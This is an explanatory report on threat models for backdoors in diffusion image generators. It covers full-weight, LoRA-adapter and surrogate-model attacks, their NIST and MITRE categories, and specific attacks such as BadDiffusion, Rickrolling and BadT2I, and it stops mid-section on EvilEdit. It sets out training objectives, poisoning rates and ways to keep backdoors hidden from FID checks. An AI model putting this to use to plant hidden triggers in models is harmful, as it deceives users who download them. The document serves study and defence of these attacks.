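# Threat models for backdoors in diffusion models: full weight access, LoRA tampering and surrogate models

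## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download and run, works this way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in such a model that appears only under a condition someone chose beforehand, such as an odd word in the prompt. The rest of the time the model draws what people ask for, so someone who types ordinary prompts has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

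Backdoors matter mostly because few people train diffusion models themselves. Training is expensive, so people download models that others have made. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) point out in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that open platforms for publishing models, such as Hugging Face, make it easier to spread manipulated ones. An attacker could publish a complete model with a backdoor in it, or a small add-on file, called a LoRA adapter, that changes a model the user already has. The attacker could also train a local substitute for a closed commercial generator and publish that. How feasible each attack is depends on what the attacker can read and change, which depends on how the models work.

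### From noise to picture

Training starts by running the process backwards. Take a photograph, which to a computer is an array of numbers $x_0$, and add a little random noise to it. Do this again and again until only static remains. This forward process involves no learning at all. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, and a convenient property of bell-curve (Gaussian) noise let them calculate $x_t$, the image after $t$ steps, without working through the earlier ones:

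$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise of the same size as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the result is 0.5 times the photograph plus about 0.87 times the noise. By the last step of the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, $\bar\alpha_t$ is roughly 0.00004 and the photograph's weight is about 0.6%, which is too small for anyone to make out a face.

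The learning lies in going the other way. A network, written $\varepsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to guess which noise went in. Training pushes down the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise, asks the network for its guess, subtracts a portion of it, adds back a small amount of fresh noise $z$, and repeats down to step zero:

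$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's noise prediction, $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise the program adds back, and $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ sets how much of the prediction it subtracts. Each step $t$ has its own $\alpha_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to and including that step.

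An attacker can exploit two features of this loop. The starting noise is an input, just as a prompt is, so a pattern hidden in the noise can serve as a trigger. The model also produces the picture through a long series of guesses, each building on the last. An attacker who can shift those guesses consistently, but only when a trigger is present, can make the model produce a different picture.

### The parts of a text-to-image model

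Denoising raw pixels is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and that generating 50,000 samples took about five days on one GPU. Its method reduces this computation by denoising a compressed version of the image, called a latent. Stable Diffusion uses this design, and three of its parts matter for the rest of this report.

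The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The denoiser is the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ from above, now working on latents. In this design it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. The image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. With a compression factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image corresponds to a 64 by 64 latent grid, which reduces the computation needed for denoising. During training, a matching image encoder compresses images into latents.

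The text gets into the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model computes the queries $Q$ from the partly denoised image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text vectors, each with its own learned weight matrix ($d$ is the length of the query and key vectors). For each location in the image, the model compares the query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values. With the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", the value for "dog" can get a large weight in the region where the dog is forming.

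A backdoor could sit in the text encoder or in the cross-attention weights. If the text encoder gives the wrong vector for a word, an unmodified denoiser will draw the wrong thing. The result is much the same if the cross-attention weights turn a correct vector into the wrong value. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers nine published attacks, includes attacks of both kinds. A user who downloads the model gets all its parts together, as several hundred million numbers or more, and cannot tell what any one of them means.

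### LoRA adapters

Suppose somebody wants a model to draw one cartoon character well. Retraining the whole denoiser would work, but it would leave them with a second full-sized denoiser to store and send around. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and people who make images have since taken it up in large numbers. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the base model and learns only a correction:

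$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

If $W$ has $n_{out}$ rows and $n_{in}$ columns, then $B$ is a tall, thin matrix of $n_{out}$ by $r$ and $A$ is a short, wide one of $r$ by $n_{in}$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 4 or 8. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the correction contributes, as *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) puts it, and has no connection with the $\alpha_t$ of the noise schedule. (Hu and colleagues write the factor as $\alpha/r$. The formula above folds the division into $\alpha$.)

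The adapter therefore stores $r(n_{in}+n_{out})$ numbers instead of the full matrix's $n_{in} \times n_{out}$, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 768 × 8 = 6,144 entries each, or 12,288 in all, which is about 2% of the full matrix. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, and for one of 4,096 by 4,096 the same rank needs about 0.4%. Hu and colleagues cut the file for an adapted GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would fill about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

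People share adapters freely because the files are quick to upload and download and work on a base model that the user already has. The user can add an adapter's correction to the model's weights without slowing the model down, and can later subtract it and add a different one. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and Hugging Face host growing numbers of adapters.

Although the adapter file is small, $BA$ is a 768 by 768 matrix that can change all 589,824 entries of $W$. The rank limits this change to eight independent directions. Making the model draw a chosen thing when a chosen word appears is a narrow change, and there is no obvious reason why eight directions would be too few for it. However, the publisher of an adapter does not control $W$, because the user chooses which base model to load the file into.

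### Triggers and targets

The trigger is the condition that activates a backdoor, and the target is the output the attacker wants when that happens. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) built a face generator that drew a cat whenever the starting noise contained a pattern of eyeglasses. Their paper, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, and a similar attack named TrojDiff were the first studies of the subject. In text-to-image models, the trigger is more often in the prompt. It may be a rare word, a character that looks almost exactly like an ordinary letter, or a meaning that the attacker can express in many wordings. The trigger may also be the presence of a second adapter.

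*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) gives a compact formal version. Let $f_\theta$ be the clean model and $f_{\theta'}$ the backdoored one, $s$ an ordinary prompt, $s \oplus \rho$ the same prompt with the trigger added, and $m$ the content the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if

$$P\big(m \in f_{\theta'}(s \oplus \rho)\big) \approx 1 \quad\text{while}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(s),\, f_{\theta'}(s)\big) < \delta$$

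for some small tolerance $\delta$. In words, the target nearly always appears with the trigger, and without the trigger the two models give nearly the same picture. An attacker who started from a clean model can check both conditions. The victim may be able to check neither, since the first requires the trigger and the second requires the clean model. The defence in that paper works from the suspect model and a known trigger phrase, without the clean weights, and even that is more than most users would have.

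Lin and colleagues sort targets by what happens to the picture. Four types cover most published attacks:

- **A fixed image.** The model produces the same picture every time, whatever the rest of the input asks for.
- **An object swap.** In an example from *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, a triggered prompt for a dog gives a cat, while ordinary prompts for dogs still give dogs.
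- **A style.** The content stays and the look changes, for instance to black and white.
- **An added patch.** A small picture appears in a corner, or a faint one covers the whole image.

They also propose a fifth type, an extra object, such as a zebra standing beside the dog that the user asked for.

Some types of target are harder to produce than others. Lin and colleagues tested versions of one attack, BadT2I, on three types, using the multimodal model GPT-4o to judge whether the target appeared. The patch appeared in 99.6% of triggered images and the black-and-white style in 91.3%, but the object swap in only 40.3%. They tentatively suggest that this method works better when the target does not contradict the prompt. That seems right, since an image can show both a dog and a corner patch, but replacing the dog with another object contradicts a prompt that asks for a dog. The claim that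 backdoor attacks work is therefore not much use unless it specifies the target.

### Jailbreaks, degraded models and malicious files

Other attacks get confused with backdoors, and the confusion matters because they call for different defences.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an unmodified model to produce something its makers tried to prevent. Truong and colleagues distinguish backdoor attackers, who tamper with the model, from attackers who cannot change its parameters but can still craft inputs that draw out sensitive content. Anyone with access to the model can look for a jailbreak, because the weakness it exploits is already there. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker adds on purpose, knowing which input will trigger it. Its target output need not break any content rule and could be as harmless as a cat in place of a dog.

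General poisoning is meant to make a model worse for everyone, whereas a backdoor is meant to go unnoticed. *Poison AI Model*, an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, separates changes limited to particular topics, concepts or facts from those meant to reduce performance generally. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reflects this difference in its index for generative AI. It lists data poisoning in general under violations of availability, which are attacks that make a system less usable. It lists backdoor poisoning under violations of integrity and privacy, but not availability.

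Malicious code in a model file is the easiest of these to confuse with a weight backdoor, because both can arrive in the same download. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* treats changing the weights, changing the model's architecture, and embedding malware as separate techniques. Embedded malware can run when somebody loads the model, because some file formats hold instructions as well as numbers. MITRE's *Embed Malware* gives the example of pickle, a Python format that can run commands while the computer unpacks the file, and warns that an infected model may still work as expected.

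Malicious code and weight backdoors can both go unnoticed in everyday use, but they do different things. Malicious code attacks the computer. It can steal files or receive remote commands, and it may do so before the model has generated any images. A weight backdoor in an image generator does nothing until someone runs the model with the trigger, and then its direct effect is a picture. A file format that stores only numbers leaves no room for malicious code, but it doesn't prevent a weight backdoor, which consists only of numbers. For the same reason, a virus scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect a weight backdoor.

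### Measuring a backdoor

Attack papers report the attack success rate (ASR) first, which is the share of triggered generations that show the target. The choice of person or model to judge whether an image shows the target can change the ASR considerably. For the same object-swap attack, EvilEdit, Lin and colleagues measured an ASR of 37.1% with an image classifier that picks from preset labels and 61.1% when they asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question. For fixed-image targets, researchers often skip ASR and measure the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the intended image.

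ASR also doesn't measure how well the rest of the image matches the prompt. In the same benchmark, the object-swap attack with the highest ASR, a version of RickRolling, reached 95% to 97%, but only 5.5% of the other content in the prompt survived in its triggered images, against 85% for EvilEdit. Given a triggered prompt for a dog on a red sofa, this version of RickRolling will very probably produce a cat but may well leave out the sofa. That won't matter to an attacker who types the trigger and only wants the cat, but a customer who uses the trigger by accident would probably notice at once that something is wrong.

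For behaviour without the trigger, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and compares the mean and covariance of the features that come out:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

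Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. The score depends on the reference set, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable. For example, Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for one model against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones.

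In the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe, a user downloads a model, computes its FID, and keeps the model if the score is at least as good as the publisher promised. The user runs this test without the trigger, so a well-made backdoored model can pass it. A good FID is therefore evidence that any backdoor has done little damage to ordinary images, but not that the model has no backdoor.

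Accidental activation is the share of prompts not meant as triggers that still set off the backdoor. This can happen because the trigger appears by chance in normal language or because the model also responds to things that resemble it. Common words therefore make poor triggers. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) cites a finding by Zhai and colleagues that using common tokens as triggers can degrade the images generated from harmless prompts.

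Some recent work measures how often backdoors fire unintentionally. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the meaning of a whole scene as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and tests the backdoor on prompts that leave out the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoored AI agents, gives a cleaner count for language models. One-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, while ASR was above 94% in every configuration. Image models may not behave the same way, but the lower rate for two-word triggers makes sense because two particular words appear together by chance less often than one word appears.

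A hypothetical example shows why a high ASR is not enough. Someone publishes a greeting card generator with a backdoor that puts a political slogan on the card. In the first month, users enter 100,000 ordinary prompts, and the attacker's associates enter 50 with the trigger. Here are three versions of the model.

| Version | ASR | Accidental activation | Slogans the attacker wanted | Slogans on other people's cards |
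|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan on every card | 100% | 100% | 50 | 100,000 |
| Trigger is a common word | 98% | 2% | 49 | 2,000 |
| Trigger is a rare phrase | 80% | 0.01% | 40 | 10 |

The first version has the highest ASR but is useless as a backdoor, because the first customer would find it. The second looks excellent in a results table, but about 98% of the slogans it prints appear on strangers' cards, and some of those strangers will complain. Only the third, which has the lowest ASR, has much chance of still being online at the end of the month. With a subtler target, such as slightly warmer colours, 2,000 accidental activations might pass without a complaint.

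## What do white-box, gray-box and black-box mean for these attacks?

A white-box attacker sees everything inside a system, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. For backdoors in published models, these labels mix what the attacker knows about a target model with what the attacker controls in the file that the victim loads.

An attacker's knowledge of a model and their ability to change it can differ widely. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and read every weight in it, but that does not let them change the copy on a stranger's computer. The publisher of a LoRA adapter controls every number in the file, but may know nothing about the base model a particular user will load it into.

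### What each attacker can do

From here on, each label refers to one attack route. A white-box attacker can read and change all the weights of the model that will be distributed. A gray-box attacker controls an adapter but not the base model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to a closed model and see its outputs, so to have a model to publish, they must train a surrogate, a local model that does the same job.

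| Route | Read | Change | Query | Publish | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (white-box) | All the model's weights | All the model's weights | Their own copy, without limit | A complete model | Download the model and run it |
| LoRA adapter (gray-box) | The adapter and, usually, a public base model | The adapter only | Their own copy of a base model with the adapter loaded | An adapter file | Load the adapter into a suitable base model, at a high enough strength |
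| Surrogate (black-box at first) | Nothing inside the closed model, everything in the surrogate | The surrogate only | The closed model, as far as its provider allows | The surrogate, as a complete model | Run the surrogate instead of the closed model |

The adapter route leaves the most to the victim. With several adapters loaded, the LoRA formula becomes a sum:

$$W' = W + \sum_i \alpha_i B_i A_i$$

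The attacker supplies only one pair, $B_i$ and $A_i$. The user chooses the base model, each adapter's strength $\alpha_i$ and which other adapters to add. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a study of poisoned add-ons for image generators, describes users doing all of this. They load an adapter made on one community model, DreamShaper, into another, majicMIX. They also merge adapters and upload the result as a new resource, which can spread a poisoned adapter further than its author could. The attacker therefore needs a backdoor that still works when other people change the base model, adjust the strength or add other adapters.

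The attacker needs very little to begin. In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which puts backdoors into image adapters, the attacker has public base weights and a small training set of ordinary captioned images plus a few that implant the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also lets the attacker fully control the training procedure, test the adapter on any input before release, and write its public description however they like.

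On every route, the trigger must also reach the running model, and a publisher can't count on that. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that attacks that hide the trigger in the starting noise have "little practical value", however high their success rate in the laboratory, because an attacker can't access the noise seed on a victim's machine. It instead proposes a model that produces malicious images at a rate the attacker sets in advance. The victim uses this model to make extra training data, and the malicious images corrupt any model the victim trains on them.

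The objection is convincing when the attack uses a noise trigger and the model runs on a private computer. It is weaker if the victim runs the model behind a public website, where the attacker can type a trigger word like any other visitor, or if the trigger is something users do anyway, such as combining two adapters.

### How published papers use the labels

The survey by Truong and colleagues defines the labels by the attacker's access to the target model. Black-box attackers get only the finished images. White-box attackers get the parameters, the architecture and the source code. Gray-box attackers can't see the parameters, but they can interfere with the generation process to extract the U-Net's intermediate output at each denoising step. *Responsible Diffusion*, a 2025 survey by Wei, Yuan and colleagues, gives almost identical definitions.

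These definitions suit privacy attacks, where an attacker can learn a good deal from the intermediate outputs about whether a particular photograph was in the training set. They are less useful for backdoors, because watching a model denoise an image does not let an attacker change the model or distribute a modified version.

Other papers apply the labels to the defender. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) presents a detection method called PureDiffusion. Its white-box defender has the model's weights and noise schedule, while its gray-box defender has neither but sees the input noise, the output image and the intermediate result of every step. The surveys call roughly the same access gray-box when an attacker has it. To make up for the missing noise schedule, the gray-box defender simulates a backdoor attack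 on a copy of the suspect model. This seems to require the weights, so the label seems to understate the access this defender needs.

The same paper also states that three well-known attacks, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, operate in "black-box scenarios". Yet it describes the first two as poisoning the training data, altering the diffusion process and modifying the training objective. In the survey by Truong, Dang and Le, black-box means access to finished images alone, which would not be enough to do this.

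*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues) also uses black-box for the detector. It considers models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an attack that retrains a small part of the U-Net, calls the usual setting black-box "from the user's perspective". The attacker controls the training data, the loss function and the training strategy, and the defender has all the parameters, so the setting is black-box only for the user.

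The same adapter file, with its weights available, could be called black-box in one paper and white-box in another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes users who treat an adapter as a "black-box artifact" although they have its weights, because they cannot independently verify who made it, how, or from what data. In *TokenScanner* (2026), a method for finding triggers in image adapters, defenders have "white-box access" to the adapter, the base model and the tokenizer (the program that splits a prompt into tokens), but do not know the trigger, the target or the type of attack.

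Some papers do use the labels for the attacker, but only for one stage of the attack. In *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), the attacker first computes an effective noise trigger and then trains the victim model to respond to it. The paper calls the attack white-box if the attacker computes the trigger on the victim model itself, and "partial black-box" if they compute it on another diffusion model as a proxy. In both cases the attacker then fine-tunes the victim model and publishes it, so the term "partial black-box" could mislead readers into thinking the attacker never touches the weights.

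None of the diffusion papers above uses "gray-box" for adapter tampering or "black-box" for training and publishing a surrogate. Such usage is rare at best, and no established convention supports it. The labels in the table are convenient names for three routes, and a reader should check whose access the terms describe in another paper before applying them there.

### Two hard cases

*LoRango* (2026) uses the term white-box for an attacker who trains an adapter for a public base model and publishes it. Its backdoor activates when a user loads two matching adapters together. The label correctly describes the attacker's knowledge, since the attacker can read the whole base model. But the attack doesn't change the base model or the code that runs it, so gray-box better describes the attacker's control.

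Labeling an attack by what the attacker knows about the base model helps predict how well they can design and test a backdoor before release, while labeling it by what they control helps predict what can go wrong afterwards. For example, if the user loads the adapter into a privately modified base model, the attacker has had access only to a related model and cannot adjust the adapter to fit the modified one.

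An attacker can also take an adapter that someone else made, add a backdoor and republish it. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for language models. The attacker has the adapter's weights, its settings, the name of its base model and examples of how people prompt it, but the paper still calls the attack black-box because the attacker lacks the original training data.

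The missing training data is an obstacle because the altered adapter still has to do its advertised job. To replace the data, Chen and colleagues use a language model to write suitable inputs, then record how the adapted model answers them. They justify the assumption that the attacker lacks the data with a survey in which about 89% of adapters either came without their training data or were trained directly on public datasets. An attacker could download a public dataset, so this combined figure does not show how often the data is unavailable.

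The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would class this attacker as gray-box, since it lists knowing a model and its parameters but not its training data as an example of gray-box knowledge. Under the definitions in the two diffusion surveys, the same attacker is white-box or very close to it, because they can see the parameters and architecture. The table above also classes the attacker as gray-box, but because the base model remains outside their control.

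### How a black-box attacker becomes white-box

On the surrogate route, the attacker starts with black-box access to one model and ends with white-box access to another. Let $g$ be a closed image generator that customers reach through a website. The attacker sends it prompts $s_1, \dots, s_n$, keeps the images $g(s_1), \dots, g(s_n)$, and trains a local model $f_\phi$ to draw similar images from the same prompts. The attacker never sees the weights of $g$, but can read and change all of the local model's weights $\phi$, which are on the attacker's own disk.

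So the attacker still has only black-box access to $g$ but has white-box access to $f_\phi$. The attacker then carries out an ordinary white-box attack, replacing $\phi$ with backdoored weights $\phi'$ and publishing the result. Because $g$ is unchanged, using the closed service does not expose anyone to this backdoor. It can reach only people who run the substitute or something built from it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, allows for this kind of change. It treats access to a model as something an adversary tries to gain, and notes that the level of access may vary during an attack. Its entry on proxy models, which PromptRiskDB's *Create Proxy AI Model* reproduces, includes copying a model through its public interface as a way to "simulate complete access" offline. The access is only simulated, because full access to $f_\phi$ is not access to $g$. The entry also describes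 a proxy as a stand-in for the model that a victim organisation uses, whereas a surrogate attacker distributes the stand-in itself.

### Where the routes fit in the NIST and MITRE categories

The current edition of the taxonomy from NIST (2025) separates what the attacker knows from what the attacker can do. White-box, gray-box and black-box describe knowledge only. For generative AI, it lists four capabilities:

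- **Training data control** means inserting or modifying training samples.
- **Query access** means sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs.
- **Resource control** means changing documents or web pages that the model will read while running.
- **Model control** means modifying the model's parameters, for instance because the weights are openly accessible.

Publishing a whole backdoored model requires model control. NIST calls this attack model poisoning (NISTAML.051) and classifies it as a supply chain attack (NISTAML.05), which exploits people's reliance on components made by others. An attacker who can only add images to someone else's training set has training data control but not model control.

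The adapter route also counts as model poisoning, but it fits less well because NIST's description mentions maliciously designed models, such as pretrained ones, and an adapter is only a correction to a model. However, NIST lists third-party plugins among the dependencies in an AI supply chain. Some researchers call LoRA adapters plugins, although NIST may have meant ordinary software.

The surrogate route requires query access first and control of a model afterwards, and NIST has no single category that covers both. The first step most closely matches model extraction, which NIST classes as a privacy violation because the attacker obtains information about a proprietary model. The match is loose if the surrogate does the same job without revealing the original's weights or architecture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, similarly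 separates stealing a model through queries, which it treats as a danger to the owner's business, from malicious weights on public sites. A company that prepares for these threats separately could miss an attacker who copies a model through queries in order to publish a malicious version.

ATLAS, by contrast, is a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A tactic is an adversary's goal and a technique is a way of achieving it, so an attack appears as a sequence of entries. In version 2026.07, the sequence for an attacker altering an open model would start with Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers obtaining models and their parameters from public sources.

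The next step is *Poison AI Model*, in which MITRE includes editing weights directly, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. The last step is *Publish Poisoned Models*, which covers both a poisoned variant of an open model and a "novel model". MITRE notes that either may reach a victim through the AI supply chain. A surrogate would usually count as novel, so its sequence is *Create Proxy AI Model*, *Poison AI Model*, then *Publish Poisoned Models*. Adapters again fit only by extension, since neither poisoning entry mentions them.

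## What can an attacker do with full access to the weights?

In a white-box attack, the attacker alters a complete model and publishes it. Researchers have found many ways to alter the model since 2022, and the fastest attack in one benchmark took 17 seconds. The attacks differ mainly in which part of the model they alter, which limits what can serve as a trigger and affects how much other behaviour changes by accident.

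### Triggers in the starting noise

BadDiffusion is the 2022 attack in which eyeglasses hidden in the noise produce a cat. Chou and colleagues built it for models that take no prompt at all. Ordinary training mixes a photograph with noise. BadDiffusion keeps this for most training examples, but for the poisoned ones it uses a different forward process:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

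Here $y$ is the target image (the cat), $r$ is an ordinary training photograph with the trigger stamped on it, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise as before. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the cat, 0.5 times the stamped photograph and about 0.87 times the noise. At the last step, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is roughly 0.00004, the weights are about 0.006 for the cat, 0.994 for the stamped photograph and 1 for the noise.

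The ordinary process starts at a face and ends at plain noise, while the altered process starts at a cat and ends at noise with eyeglasses in it. Generation runs these processes backwards, so a network that has learned both will turn plain noise into a face and noise with eyeglasses in it into the cat.

The network's job is still to guess the noise, but for poisoned examples the attacker changes the correct answer from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + k_t r$, where

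$$k_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}$$

This choice comes from the sampling formula in the first section, where the program multiplies the network's guess by $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ before subtracting it. The product $c_t k_t$ is $1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, the amount of $r$ that one step of the altered forward process adds. Each generation step therefore removes as much of the stamped photograph as the matching forward step added, until only the cat remains. The user's sampling program does this without modification.

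When generating, the attacker adds only the trigger to the noise, with no photograph under it. This presumably works because the photographs vary during training while the trigger stays the same, so the trigger is the only part of $r$ consistently paired with the cat.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel images, poisoning 5% of the training set was enough for the backdoor to work with most combinations of trigger and target. Altering an existing model gave better ordinary images than training a backdoored one from scratch, and took an eighth as many passes over the data. On larger pictures of faces, a model had an FID about 10% better than the clean original even when half of its training examples were poisoned, possibly because of the extra training. A user who chose between the two by FID would pick the backdoored model.

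*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) widened the range of targets. The trigger is either a picture blended into the noise or a patch placed on part of it. The target can be a single image, any member of a class the model already draws, or any member of a class outside its training data. The attack success rate reached up to 96.9% for a class already in a set of celebrity faces, and always exceeded 98% for outside classes.

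TrojDiff generates its triggered images with an attacker-designed sampling procedure that includes the trigger in the calculation at every step. Users run the ordinary procedure, so an attacker who publishes the weights must also control the program that runs them to produce these images.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, removed that requirement and put the earlier formula into a general form:

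$$x_t = \hat\alpha(t)\,y + \hat\rho(t)\,r + \hat\beta(t)\,\varepsilon$$

The three functions set how much target, stamped photograph and noise the mixture contains at each step. BadDiffusion is one special case of this framework, and another covers score-based models, a related family in which the image keeps its full weight while the noise increases. The framework also works with nine off-the-shelf samplers, the programs that carry out the denoising steps.

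The choice of sampler can determine whether a backdoor works. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, while others, which are often faster, add none. BadDiffusion fails on samplers that add none because they need a correction for $r$ twice as large. An attacker who uses a noise trigger therefore seems to have to guess during training which kind of sampler the victim will use.

*VillanDiffusion* also puts triggers in captions. The attacker trains the denoiser on the target image paired with captions that contain the trigger, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss. This should avoid the problem, because there is no $r$ for the sampler to remove. The attacker also doesn't have to get a pattern into the noise on somebody else's machine. Most later work on text-to-image models uses caption triggers.

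### Changing the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, left the denoiser alone and changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept a frozen copy of the clean encoder, $E$, and trained a second copy, $\tilde E$, to minimise

$$L = d\big(E(s),\,\tilde E(s)\big) + \beta\, d\big(E(s^*),\,\tilde E(s\oplus\rho)\big)$$

averaged over many prompts $s$. Here $d$ measures the distance between two encoded prompts, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The first term keeps ordinary prompts where the clean encoder puts them. The second pulls prompts containing the trigger $\rho$ towards $s^*$, a prompt of the attacker's choice. In one version, $s^*$ is a fixed sentence that replaces whatever the user asked for. In the other, it is the user's own prompt with an attribute added, such as a black-and-white style.

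This training uses English sentences and no images. Struppek and colleagues reported that training one backdoor took about 100 seconds on one data-centre GPU, and they put up to 32 in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. The attacker does not need to know what the victim will use the encoder for. When the researchers used the encoder with 32 backdoors in an image search engine, the triggers made it return images close to the attacker's target prompts.

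The method can only redirect prompts, so changing the encoder cannot make the model generate anything the denoiser cannot produce. A single trigger character sometimes leaves traces of the original prompt in the image, and the attack had limited success in changing the appearance of celebrities.

Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deliver the trigger through a tool that offers to improve people's prompts. The tool would insert a character that looks like a normal letter, and the user would paste the result into the generator. This is plausible, but the victim would have to use both the attacker's model and the attacker's tool.

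The same technique has a benign use, so an altered encoder is not proof of an attack. The researchers made the encoder ignore words associated with nudity by treating those words as triggers and mapping them to nothing.

### Retraining the denoiser

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) describe BadT2I, an attack that retrains the U-Net and leaves the text encoder unchanged. To make a patch appear in generated images, the attacker trains on images containing the patch, paired with captions containing the trigger. A second loss penalises the retrained U-Net when its noise predictions on ordinary prompts differ from those of a frozen clean copy.

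Swapping one object for another takes more care, because a small set of new pictures could spoil the model's general ability. Suppose the attacker wants cats in place of dogs. They take photographs of cats with their captions, then write a second version of each caption with "dog" in place of "cat" and the trigger added. Training compares two guesses about the same noisy cat photograph:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_{\mathrm{dog+trigger}}) - \varepsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c_{\mathrm{cat}})\rVert^2\right]$$

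Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the photograph, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the frozen clean denoiser, $\varepsilon_{\theta'}$ is the one in training, and the two $c$ terms are the encoded captions. The new denoiser learns to respond to a dog caption containing the trigger as the clean one responds to a cat caption. Because the clean model's predictions serve as the training targets, the attacker needs at most 500 ordinary captioned photographs and doesn't have to edit cats into pictures of dogs.

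Zhai and colleagues argue that encoder attacks can tamper with images only to a limited extent because they leave the denoising process untouched. This is clearly right for patches, since a prompt can hardly describe a particular arrangement of pixels in a particular corner precisely enough. The argument is weaker for styles and objects that the model can already draw, because a changed prompt is often all the attacker needs.

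### Editing cross-attention

Retraining 859 million weights is a laborious way to make a model confuse dogs with cats. The denoiser takes in text only through the key and value matrices of its cross-attention layers. EvilEdit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, changes these matrices directly. If $W$ is one of them and $W'$ is its replacement, the aim is roughly

$$W' c_{\mathrm{trigger}} \approx W c_{\mathrm{target}}$$

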